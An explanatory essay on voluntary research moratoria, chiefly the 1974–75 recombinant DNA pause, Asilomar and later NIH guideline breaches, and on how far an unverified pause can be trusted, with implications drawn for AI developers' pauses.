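# Voluntary scientific moratoria without verification: why some held, why some failed, and what this implies for AI developers

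## What a voluntary moratorium is, and how anyone can tell that it held

A voluntary moratorium is a temporary halt to a specific kind of research that researchers or firms adopt without any law requiring it. The best-known one began in July 1974, when a committee of eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Influenza researchers paused part of their work in 2012, and geneticists have argued for years over a halt to heritable changes in human embryos. In 2026, companies building the most advanced AI models began to announce pauses and delays.

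In the scientific cases, nobody had the job of checking whether people kept their word. The 1974 pause still has a reputation as a success, which raises the question of whether AI developers could also restrain themselves without anyone checking. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines "moratorium" and "success", and writers have used both words loosely.

### Moratoria and their neighbours

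Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, define a moratorium as the temporary suspension of an activity that is otherwise permitted, so a laboratory that stops doing something illegal is not observing a moratorium. The suspension also needs an end condition, which can be a fixed date (usually with room to extend it) or an event that ends it. An open-ended halt therefore doesn't meet their definition. Kaan and colleagues also want drafters to specify exactly what they are prohibiting, what exceptions they allow and on what grounds, though real moratoria have been less precise.

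A safety guideline lets the work go on under conditions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued one for recombinant DNA in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how it assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on exit (P4). It also assigned a level of biological containment, which at the middle grade meant using bacteria so weakened that about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money. Breaching a guideline usually means doing permitted work in the wrong way, which is harder for outsiders to notice than the work itself.

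Professional norms are vaguer still, being shared judgements about what a decent member of the field does not do, often with no agreed text or end date. Hank Greely, a law professor writing in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, gives human reproductive cloning as an example. Scientists in the area almost universally denounced it, but as far as he could recall, nobody formally called for a moratorium. Greely also distinguishes the funding ban, which the funder imposes. In October 2014 the US government suspended funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new or stronger properties such as easier spread. The suspension could bind only people who wanted the government's money.

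An arrangement can have legal force without verification, or verification without legal force. Treaties bind states in law, but some lack a verification regime, which is a standing arrangement that gives someone the task, access and powers to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975 according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It made no allowance for inspections, which *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* gives as a reason for its weak effect.

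These categories also overlap. On the day the influenza researchers announced their pause, US agencies that conduct or fund such research said they would abide by it too, as CIDRAP News reported in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). For an American laboratory that depended on federal grants, the voluntary pause was therefore somewhat like a funding ban. Ron Fouchier, the lead signer, acknowledged that he and the other organisers were worried the government might step in. "Voluntary" here means that no law required the halt, even if the people who agreed to it were under pressure.

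### Three cases that are not the same kind of thing

Three episodes carry most of the weight in what follows.

- **Recombinant DNA.** Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment while others assessed the hazards. A conference at Asilomar, California, ended the pause in February 1975, and the NIH guidelines followed.
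- **H5N1 influenza.** In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to stop work that would make this bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals, at first for 60 days. They extended the pause and lifted it in January 2013.
- **Human germline editing.** This means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change, and by 2018 there was wide opposition to starting a pregnancy that way, though not agreement on whether the step was forbidden or only premature. He Jiankui, a researcher in China, did it anyway and revealed it that year.

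The recombinant DNA moratorium was a short pause followed by guidelines, the H5N1 moratorium was a pause with a list of signatories, and the one on germline editing was a norm whose wording was in dispute. These differences affect what one can ask about compliance. The H5N1 signatories are named, so in principle one could check each of them. The 1974 call for a pause on recombinant DNA work had eleven signatories, who invited everybody else to join them, so there is no full list of who had promised to pause. For germline editing, Kaan and colleagues cite a survey of 18 countries in which clinical use was generally banned, but some bans had exceptions and other rules were too vague to give clear guidance. By their definition of a moratorium, it is doubtful that He Jiankui broke one. He did break a norm, and any account of his case has to consider how clear that norm was.

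### Three things "nobody could check" might mean

People often say that nobody could check promises like these. This can describe at least three situations, with very different implications.

In some moratoria, a breach leaves nothing for an outsider to find. If a biologist had done one of the deferred DNA-joining experiments in the autumn of 1974, sterilised the dishes and told no one, there would have been no evidence outside the laboratory. Inspectors would hardly have helped unless one had been in the room.

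In other cases, a breach could be found, but nobody is responsible for looking. In the 1974 letter, for example, Berg and colleagues asked the NIH director to consider establishing an advisory committee to study the hazards, develop ways to contain them and draft guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. None of their recommendations assigned anyone to check whether laboratories were complying, though a few dozen telephone calls might have revealed a lot.

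The remaining possibility is informal visibility, where breaches come out without an inspector, through publication, colleagues, suppliers, leaks or journalists. Academic science has a good deal of it because researchers get credit for a result only once other people know about it. A researcher who breaks a pause must therefore either reveal the breach or give up most of the reward. Gatekeepers add to the exposure. Kaan and colleagues list journals, funders, universities, biotechnology companies and fertility clinics among the bodies that can refuse to take part in work they find unethical. A body that has to approve work will usually learn of it. Some evidence suggests that expected exposure affects conduct. In a Dutch survey by Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, researchers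 who thought reviewers likely to detect bad practice had lower odds of admitting to fabrication or falsification (odds ratio 0.62). This evidence is only suggestive because it is a correlation in self-reported data.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how the three can mix. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, then set up Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974 to continue weapons work under cover of civilian biotechnology. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counts 52 sites and says that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. No inspector had the right to visit, and a weapons programme does not need to publish, so the usual route to exposure was closed. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that a Russian magazine had reported an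 explosion there by November. Soviet authorities denied it and turned away independent investigators. Firm knowledge reached the West after a senior insider defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the accident in 1992.

How soon a breach would surface therefore matters as well as whether it would, at least where the other parties are holding back because they believe everyone else is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses game theory to analyze a possible US–Chinese deal to restrain AI. In its model, an agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond to the other's secret advance, so news of a breach that arrived thirteen years late would be of little use to either.

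### What it takes to say that a moratorium held

It seems reasonable to say that a moratorium held if three things are true:

1. The work it covered stopped.
2. That work would otherwise have gone on.
3. The stop lasted until the end condition.

We can only judge whether a moratorium held if we know what work it covered, and these texts covered less than their reputations suggest. The 1974 letter deferred experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and experiments that would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. Berg and colleagues asked only that plans to splice ordinary animal DNA into bacterial plasmids (small self-copying rings of DNA) be "carefully weighed", so a scientist who weighed such a plan and went ahead in October 1974 did not breach the moratorium. The influenza researchers stopped making more transmissible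 viruses and stopped experiments with the live strains already shown to spread between ferrets, but as CIDRAP News pointed out, their statement did not mention postponing publication of the two studies that had caused the controversy.

Casual accounts skip the requirement that the work would otherwise have gone on. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued for a similar requirement when judging treaties. A high rate of compliance may show only that states signed treaties asking for little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues were replying to scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people thought. They compare this conclusion to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds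 that orchestras with a quarter of the former rehearsal time make no more mistakes than the others and decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the under-rehearsed orchestras had switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two states begin with tariffs of 100%, and if one cheats on a treaty to cut them, the other retaliates by abandoning the deal. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit, so a record of keeping shallow promises without enforcement is little evidence that parties would keep deep ones.

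Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, supplies a real case. For most of their history the international whaling agreements set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect and meant almost nothing. (It may not even have been that good, since Raustiala adds in a footnote that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data.)

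A scientific pause in which participants gave up nothing is open to the same objection. How much they gave up can only be estimated, but one sign is that experiments planned or begun before the pause resumed soon after it. The 1974 letter provides some evidence of this kind, since Berg and colleagues wrote that several groups were already planning such work and that adherence would mean postponing or perhaps abandoning worthwhile experiments. The original 60-day term of the H5N1 pause seems less demanding, because a laboratory can easily spend two months on analysis and paperwork. That case is interesting because the pause was extended to about a year.

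It can be hard to tell whether a moratorium lasted until its end condition was met. The 1974 pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways of preventing spread, but the letter did not specify who would decide that either had happened. The H5N1 pause had an end date, but it was later moved. After almost eight months, its initiators argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* that some countries had met the biosafety and biosecurity conditions and that approved researchers there should resume. When the pause formally ended in January 2013, work in the United States had still not restarted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security*. If the people bound by a moratorium also decide when its end condition has been met, the claim that it lasted until then can become true by definition. A norm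 with no end date, like the one on germline editing, can only be judged by how well it held over a given period.

One breach does not show that a promise had no effect. *How compliance understates effectiveness* treats compliance and effectiveness as separate scales, so a rule can have many violators and still change what most people do. Whether a moratorium held is also a separate question from whether it was a good idea. Katja Grace studied Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) concluded that the dangers behind the conference turned out to be effectively nonexistent, and that the conference probably improved laboratory safety and plausibly averted regulation. These conclusions don't show whether people kept to the pause.

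### Why a clean record is weak evidence

The National Library of Medicine history calls the 1974 moratorium "universally observed", and the Federation of American Scientists uses almost the same words. Neither explains how anyone knows this. Both may well be right, but they seem to be reporting only that no breach became public.

The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on the chance, *d*, that a breach would have come to light by now. If there are no false alarms, a clean record multiplies the odds that a breach occurred by 1 − *d*. For someone who starts out thinking a breach as likely as not, a clean record should lower their estimate from 50% to about 9% if *d* is 90%, but only to 47% if *d* is 10%. A clean record is therefore good evidence in a field where everyone publishes and gossips, and very poor evidence about a closed weapons institute. By 1979, when Biopreparat was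 several years old, a senior British official was describing any biological weapons threat as "nebulous", Davis reports. *d* also rises over time, so a clean record is weaker evidence for a pause that ended last month than for one in 1974, since people who worked in laboratories then have had half a century to talk.

Surveys of scientific misconduct give another reason not to assume that a moratorium held just because no one reported a breach. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli 2009) pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. Gopalakrishna and colleagues surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands, using a method that relies on chance to hide individual answers, and estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified it within three years. These people broke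 a rule that no scientist disputes. The comparison is loose, because every researcher has chances to tidy up a result, whereas few laboratories could have done the experiments the moratoria covered. Also, only about a fifth of those invited at the participating Dutch institutions responded. Still, it would be surprising if researchers obeyed a letter in a journal more reliably than they obey the ban on making up data.

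### The evidence available

The sections below start with case histories because they are the only direct record of scientists making such promises under real temptation. They can show who knew what, who could have stopped whom, and how breaches were discovered. They are poor at separating causes, since a small field, worried funders and a threat of legislation tend to occur together. There are also very few of them. Greely, in the Stanford Law School post, thought that a couple of examples were too few to support any conclusion about how effective the Asilomar process is. There have been more since, but not enough for statistics, and much of the testimony comes from people who organised the pauses and had reason to think well of them.

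Theory can show what follows from a set of incentives, even in situations that have not yet arisen. The tariff model gives a reason, without using any historical evidence, to expect deep promises to need more enforcement than shallow ones. But theory cannot show that its own assumptions are true. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, mutual restraint benefits both countries under the assumed payoffs, but the proof will not reassure a reader who doubts that governments see the payoffs that way.

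In laboratory experiments, volunteers make promises and then play games for money. Researchers can change one condition at a time, such as whether players can see each other's choices, and so isolate causes that are hard to separate in historical cases. The experiments are less realistic, though, because the stakes are small, the session is over in an afternoon, and nobody's career or company depends on the result.

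Observing AI companies provides direct evidence about the actors in question, but the record is short and comes largely from the companies themselves. Outsiders can read that a firm paused something, but few have the access generally needed to find out whether the covered work stopped and whether the firm would otherwise have done it that month.

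## The 1974–75 pause on recombinant DNA research

### From one experiment to a public letter

The pause grew out of an experiment that one laboratory planned in 1971 and then dropped. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 had already reached millions of people through contaminated polio vaccine, with no sign of extra cancers, but nobody knew what bacteria carrying its genes might do. In June 1971 Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues, and that autumn he told his group to postpone putting the DNA into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), written by the director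 of the NIH from 1975 to 1981, is the fullest account of what followed Pollack's call.

The laboratory lost its lead by holding back alone. In 1972 Mertz found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so that pieces from any two sources will join. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how she used it to make SV40 hybrids that could in theory have copied themselves in bacteria. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried this, she said she had autoclaved them instead. Stanley Cohen, in Stanford's genetics department, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco, used material without tumour viruses and reached that step first, joining two plasmids and growing the result in *E. coli* by March 1973.

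Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting of specialists. Some attendees asked for a session on the hazards. According to *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984), 78 of about 90 participants then voted to send a letter of concern to the US National Academy of Sciences, but the vote to publish it passed by only 48 to 42. The Academy asked Berg for advice.

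Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. They agreed to hold an international conference, and Norton Zinder then remarked that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Russell stresses that the decision to hold the conference came first. The letter calling for the pause was meant to cover the months until the conference, planned for early 1975, so researchers could see roughly how long they would have to wait.

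The group spent two and a half months on drafts and presented the idea at meetings in Belgium and at Cold Spring Harbor, so many of the people it concerned had heard about it before publication. When Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had been at the MIT meeting, he threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign, and Boyer and two more Stanford scientists also joined. The eleven signatories therefore included Cohen and Boyer, who had just made the technique work. In *DOOMSDAY*, Time could find no such attempt at self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data.

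### What the letter asked for

Set out in full, the two kinds of experiment that Berg and his co-signatories asked scientists to defer were:

- making new self-copying plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, new combinations of resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where the strains did not already have them;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses, or any other animal viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that could copy itself.

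The milder request, to weigh experiments with ordinary animal DNA carefully, also covered joining that DNA to viruses that infect bacteria. The stated reason was that many kinds of animal cell contain sequences in common with tumour viruses. The requests did not cover other work, so a laboratory could go on cutting and mapping DNA with enzymes, or move bacterial genes around as long as they conferred no new resistance or toxin.

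Somewhat oddly, the moratorium did not cover an experiment that Yi regards as a catalyst for it. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's graduate students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria. Yi considers the result a catalyst because it suggested that any gene could be put into a plasmid. Scientists who wanted to repeat the experiment in the autumn of 1974 would have been advised only to be careful.

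*Nature* dropped three words from an important paragraph of the letter, and some British readers took it for a ban on all work with self-copying plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, who had studied plasmids for years, complained in print that the letter was pompous, then apologised on television after learning what it was intended to mean. Berg disliked the word "moratorium", which he thought the press had supplied. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, wanted the request to go further and sent about a thousand scientists a sixteen-page memorandum proposing to defer four types of experiment.

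### Did people comply, and did anyone look?

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the moratorium "was universally observed", a phrase the National Library of Medicine also uses. Singer had co-chaired the Gordon Conference and helped Berg organise Asilomar, so this is the organisers' own judgement, and they give no evidence for it. Russell found a somewhat firmer basis in the NIH's 1977 defence of the claim, which cited informal communication within the field and an inspection of journals published during and after the deferral.

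Someone did check for violations, but only afterwards and only in published papers. A search of journals would probably catch a scientist who quickly published a deferred experiment to claim priority. It would miss an unreported failure, and also a laboratory that held back a good result until the rules allowed the work, since papers rarely give the date of an experiment.

The frog experiment suggests that nobody was watching the field closely enough to catch an experiment in progress, though successful results came out quickly. Yi reports that Berg did not know about the experiment until it was complete, although Morrow was his student. Morrow presented the result to the Stanford biochemists in October 1973, and by November Mertz was writing about it excitedly to a colleague at MIT.

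There were also few people to watch. Russell says only a handful of scientists worldwide were doing recombinant DNA work at the time, though many hoped to start. By 1978 about fifty American and forty-five British laboratories were using the methods. Nobody seems to have counted the laboratories in 1974, but a reasonable guess is that about ten were already joining DNA and a few dozen more could have begun within months. People who had signed the letter ran several of those ten.

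Control of the materials mattered less than one might expect. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme EcoRI, but he shared it generously. He told Gitschier, in *Wonderful Life*, that someone from Berg's laboratory had come away with "enough enzyme to last a lifetime". Cohen required recipients of his plasmid to promise not to insert tumour viruses or anything that would make *E. coli* more resistant to antibiotics, and not to pass the plasmid on without the same assurances. These private controls broke down as other laboratories discovered useful plasmids of their own.

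Funders probably mattered more, at least in Europe. In July 1974 Britain's Medical Research Council sent confidential letters to the directors of its laboratories that in effect banned the deferred experiments. According to Russell, the ban also covered the work with animal DNA on which Berg's group had advised only caution. In France, Fredrickson notes, the government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium that summer when it reviewed grants. Scientists who depended on either body had little choice but to comply. The American request had weaker backing from funders, though the NIH agreed to set up the advisory committee that Berg's group had asked for and to support the conference. Scientists hoping for NIH grants could therefore tell that their main funder leaned toward the pause.

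Evidence from the same field and years suggests that scientists did not always keep such promises. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, worked with hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus. From about 1972, the NIH shared such viruses only with outside researchers who signed a memorandum promising certain precautions. According to Fredrickson, a number of them broke the agreement, and Lewis told the Asilomar conference that some had passed samples on without getting any promise from the next user. Each of these researchers had signed a promise, which the recipients of the Berg letter never did. The pause most likely held better because the deferred experiments were conspicuous and the wait was short, whereas handing a tube to a friend is a small, private act that never appears in a paper, and the duty not to do it had no end.

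Any compliance with the pause can only have come from scientists who worked in the open. Two drafts of the letter urged governments to prevent the use of the new methods in biological weapons, but the group removed that paragraph. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who signed the letter, later explained that discussing the subject would have required classified data, and that nobody believed their moratorium would stop the CIA or the army. During the same months, the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons organization.

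Some of the deferred work would otherwise have gone ahead. Curtiss, for example, pledged in his memorandum to stop plasmid experiments that he was "currently engaged in". Other scientists had less to give up. Cohen and Boyer had published their main results by May 1974, and Berg had given up his virus experiment years before.

The pause probably held among academic laboratories. Russell, who worked through the archive of interviews and letters at MIT, concludes that a worldwide deferral occurred, and Fredrickson, who drew on the same archive, reports no breach. Both accounts are better evidence than the organisers' word, but no one was in a position to know that the pause was "universally observed".

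### The patent

The letter covered experiments but not commerce. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported on the frog experiment and speculated about bacteria that could make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and approached Cohen about patenting the work. Cohen hesitated, then agreed. He submitted an invention disclosure on 24 June, about a month before the publication of the letter, which he and Boyer both signed. Stanford filed the patent application in November, in the middle of the pause.

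The patent application did not breach the pause, since it rested on experiments that Cohen and Boyer had already done. But it looked bad, and the people involved knew it. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign papers giving up any claim to be inventors, and in January 1975 Morrow wrote to Berg, who was preparing for Asilomar. Two weeks before the conference, Reimers warned a Stanford administrator that filing for a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow" might look bad. People meeting in Berg's office considered handing the invention to an outside body or abandoning the patent, but Stanford went ahead. The university's lawyer said that neither inventor would profit personally from the patent. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976.

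Stanford also presented the patent as a safety measure. Reimers assured the NIH in a letter that the university would use its rights to prevent misuse, but he conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint. Cohen later said that industrial licensees would have to follow the NIH guidelines.

The filing is a useful test of informal visibility because it was newsworthy and several people knew about it. Yi finds that some participants at Asilomar seem to have heard of it, but that few people knew before or during the meeting. Berg reportedly worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. The people who knew had reasons not to spread the news, and they kept this fairly large secret for three months in a small, talkative field. Scientists who ran a deferred experiment during the pause would have found it harder to hide for long, because they would have wanted academic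 credit for it, but that incentive is weaker where the value of the work is commercial.

### What Asilomar decided

About 150 people, nearly all of them working scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 were American, and the rest came from twelve other countries. David Baltimore, a virologist on the organising committee, told them at the start that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

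Three working groups had prepared reports, and they disagreed about how much caution was necessary. The group on plasmids and bacterial viruses proposed six classes of experiment, each with its own physical precautions. The group on animal viruses thought the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses were enough for most experiments, but Lewis wrote a minority report because he wanted to wait until safer carriers existed. The third group dealt with DNA from animals and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. It was most afraid of "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up an entire genome and clones the fragments without knowing what each one contains.

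No one could quantify any of these risks, and the experiments that might have done so were among those in question. A proposal that did not depend on knowing the risk got the meeting moving. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on biological containment, which meant weakening the bacteria and the plasmids and viruses used as carriers. Anderson and a British colleague had brought evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was already unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. A weakened strain would still give protection if a filter failed or a technician was careless. That evening several specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, stayed up and designed a safer version on paper.

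The organisers then spent the last night turning all this into a scheme:

1. They cut the six classes to four, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk.
2. They ranked experiments by the source of the DNA. Bacteria, plasmids and bacterial viruses came at the low end, animal viruses in the middle, and DNA from animals and other higher organisms towards the top.
3. They matched the estimated risk to containment, combining physical barriers with weakened hosts. Investigators were to add more if they thought an experiment needed it.
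4. They kept some experiments off limits altogether. Russell says that the meeting agreed such experiments existed but did not define them there. Yi adds that certain work with plasmids and antibiotic resistance genes ended up in the prohibited class.

The general pause therefore ended, while a narrower deferral continued under the new rules. Berg had hoped a consensus would simply become obvious, but on the final morning Brenner pushed for a show of hands on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Shortly after noon, Berg called a vote on the whole provisional statement. Only four or five people opposed it, including Cohen, who protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

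The next day the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States. The restrictions had begun as an appeal from eleven scientists, but now they came from the body that paid for most of the work. The known violations occurred after stricter NIH guidelines replaced the interim rules in July 1976.

The letter called for the pause to last until the hazards were better understood or containment was adequate, and it is debatable whether either condition was met. Berg and Singer admit that the conference had few data for a scientifically defensible judgement, and the safer virus had been devised only the night before and existed only on paper. The pause seems to have ended mainly because the conference date had arrived and most of those present were satisfied with a promise of precautions. It is hard to say how much longer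 they would have waited.

### The dissenters

The loudest objections at Asilomar came from people who thought the precautions excessive. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that the recommendations would become legislation and delay the benefits of the research. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without the categories of restriction that the plasmid group wanted. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months to make him abandon a movement he had helped to start. Watson preferred to rely on common sense and accept that a careless scientist might be sued. Lederberg and Watson both voted against the final statement. A few years later, according to Distillations, Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of.

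Anderson complained that hardly anybody in the room had handled dangerous germs. He called them "a bunch of innocents abroad", but voted for the statement because he had not had time to consider all the issues. By 1979 Cohen had decided that the letter was not responsible after all. He said the signatories had no evidence of a hazard and could only say that they were not certain there was none, which is true of almost any experiment. Russell replies that one should judge the decision by what the signatories knew in 1974, when they had reasoned grounds for concern and were asking for research to settle the matter. Russell's defence of the signatories seems right, but Cohen's point is still a problem for anyone who wants a general rule about when to pause.

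Lederberg and Watson argued their case openly and tried to win the vote. There is no sign that either thought his disagreement entitled him to go ahead alone, and both had little reason to do so because a conference was already scheduled.

### Who framed the question

Historians have questioned who controlled the discussion more than whether the pause was necessary. Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the controversy both Fredrickson and Yi draw on, criticised the selection of participants, the unclear decision-making, the handling of dissent and the lack of public participation. At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but did not invite him. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they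 file nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public had a say. Copies circulated, but participants never formally discussed it.

Critics argue that scientists defined the problem as a technical one about laboratory safety because only they could solve it. Berg's recollections give this some support. *Trust in Science* quotes him as writing that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". EMBO, the European molecular biology organisation, recalls that its former executive director John Tooze also worried about rules that would make the research almost impossible.

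Berg and Singer answer that the agenda was deliberately narrow because time at Asilomar was short, the possible danger to public health was urgent, and it was premature to debate applications that were speculative and certainly not imminent. This is fairly convincing about the engineering of human beings. It is weaker about commerce, because Stanford had filed its patent three months before the meeting and Boyer had been thinking about making human insulin since 1974. The shortage of time is also a weak defence, since the organisers wrote the programme themselves. Krimsky admits, however, that a more open process risked losing control of the issues. Such a process might well have failed to produce agreed rules in three and a half days.

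Self-interest may help explain why scientists kept to the pause, though it does not make the pause less genuine. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, that injured laboratory workers could sue, and that even the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over their experiments. Fredrickson recalls that this made the scientists more determined to show they could manage the problem themselves. A scientist who expected legislators to step in if the field looked reckless had a selfish reason to hold back, and a reason to be angry with any colleague who did not.

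## Breaches of the recombinant DNA guidelines and how they came to light

On 23 June 1976 the NIH replaced its interim rules, which had lasted about sixteen months, with full guidelines. Within a year a laboratory had broken the new guidelines. Nobody has documented a breach of the 1974 pause, so these later cases are the best evidence of how a breach in this field became known, how long that took and what happened to the person responsible.

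### Whom the guidelines bound, and who was watching

The guidelines set containment levels for experiments and also restricted the materials. Researchers could splice mammalian DNA only into plasmids that the NIH had certified as safe for the purpose, and in January 1977 there were just two.

The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so they applied to all research that the agency funded. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, explained in April 1981 that they also covered work funded by others if it took place at an institution that received NIH money for recombinant DNA research. A company working in its own laboratory with its own money could legally ignore them.

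The NIH relied on the scientist in charge of a project to report problems in writing to its Office of Recombinant DNA Activities and to a biosafety committee at the scientist's own institution. Institutions also filed a memorandum on each of the more sensitive experiments, certifying that the experiment followed the rules. The NIH did not send inspectors to university laboratories, so the office worked mostly from these documents. It described itself as "desperately understaffed".

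The local committees were closer to the work, but they often consisted largely of the researcher's colleagues, and they could review only the work that someone reported to them. In a survey for GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, 35% of committee chairs at public institutions and 26% at companies thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing their review was going on without their knowledge. GAO also looked at 25 universities where researchers had said in 1984 that they might release engineered organisms outdoors within five years. At 16 of them, the committee chair had reviewed no such proposal and expected none in the next two years. Some of those researchers had probably dropped their plans, but it is unlikely that all had.

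One of GAO's examples came from Montana State University. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a plant scientist there, injected elm trees on campus with an engineered bacterium, although the Environmental Protection Agency had told him he needed its approval first. The university's biosafety committee learned of the experiment almost four weeks later, when he wrote to ask for a review. It then emerged that he had run similar experiments in four states since as early as 1983. The committee decided that the NIH guidelines probably didn't apply, because it did not think the bacterium contained recombinant DNA, but it would have been just as unaware of the work if it had clearly violated the guidelines.

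### Three breaches and a false alarm

Accounts differ on how many times researchers broke the guidelines. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, counts two known violations, at San Francisco and Los Angeles. The Office of Technology Assessment had counted three by April 1981. Its references show that the latest was the San Diego case, which Cook-Deegan leaves out. Its count presumably also included the Harvard case, which he does not consider a violation. Excluding Harvard, the two accounts together give three breaches, at San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego.

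| Case | Rule broken | How it came to light | Delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco, January–March 1977 | Used a plasmid that the NIH had not certified | Rumour from a technician, then a reporter | About eight months | None from the NIH or the university |
| Charles Thomas, Harvard Medical School, 1977–78 | None, but a memorandum was missing | Environmental group's request for NIH records | Not applicable | Recombinant DNA grants frozen for five months |
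| Ian Kennedy, San Diego, 1980 | Cloned the wrong virus | Apparently questions from his own students | Unknown | One-day suspension; he left within months |
| Martin Cline, Los Angeles, July 1980 | Put recombinant DNA into two patients without approval | Rumours among specialists, then a newspaper | About three months | Lost his department chair and several grants |

Several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, and the best tool was a new plasmid, pBR322, designed by two researchers in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco. In mid-January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322 but wanted more safety data before the director certified it. Boyer telephoned the news to his laboratory, and a colleague passed it on to Axel Ullrich, who had been in the United States for only six months. Ullrich apparently didn't know that approval was different from certification,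 and he began work on the rat insulin gene. Peter Seeburg, another young researcher at the university, used the same plasmid for growth hormone.

At a meeting on 4 February, Ullrich learned that pBR322 was not certified. His group made no new clones after that, but it kept growing and examining its existing ones until at least 3 March. William Rutter, who chaired the department, then telephoned the NIH's deputy director for science, DeWitt Stetten. Rutter later testified that he wanted to convey the fact but "not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. In May the university announced at a press conference that it had cloned the gene, but did not mention the breach.

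The chair of the university's biosafety committee heard a rumour that month, through a technician in Rutter's laboratory. He raised it with the committee in June, but its members did not get enough detail to recognise a violation. On 9 September Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, rang the NIH office that administered the guidelines, and its director seems to have learned of the breach from his questions. Wade's article appeared on 30 September. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), other scientists only then began to question openly how the group had worked so fast under such strict rules, when a Harvard team was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. The university and the NIH both investigated and took no further action.

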